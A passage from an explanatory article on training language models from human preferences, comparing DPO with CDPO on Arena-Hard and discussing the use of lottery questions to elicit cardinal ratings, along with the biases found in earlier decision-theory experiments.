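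| β | DPO, weighted by amount | CDPO, weighted by amount |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 47.2% | 75.6% |
| 0.1 | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| 0.25 | 22.8% | 28.2% |

On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that compares answers with those of GPT-4, CDPO won 5.9% of comparisons and DPO 3.8%. That is about 55% more wins, but the difference is 2.1 percentage points, both models nearly always lost, and the paper gives no margin of error for the difference. A win rate also can't show whether the extra wins came on the prompts that matter most. On three tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two methods scored within half a point of each other.

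### Asking about lotteries

Whitfill and Slocum suggest that future work could also collect cardinal ratings by asking annotators to choose between lotteries. An annotator could choose between B for certain and a 60% chance of A with a 40% chance of C, and a few such questions would locate B on the scale between A and C. The answers would measure what a sampling system needs without assuming anything about money or the meaning of errors. Separate questions about each prompt would still not measure the exchange rate between prompts. To find it, the annotator would have to compare models across several prompts, as in the first experiment.

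Lottery questions have their own distortions. Davidson and Marschak offered their students only wagers, because a liking or dislike for gambling could have affected a choice between a wager and a sure thing. In a related experiment that Baccelli and Mongin describe, participants seemed to prefer betting on heads to betting on tails, and on odd numbers to even ones. Suppes and his colleagues had to use dice marked with nonsense syllables to get people to treat equally likely outcomes as equally likely.
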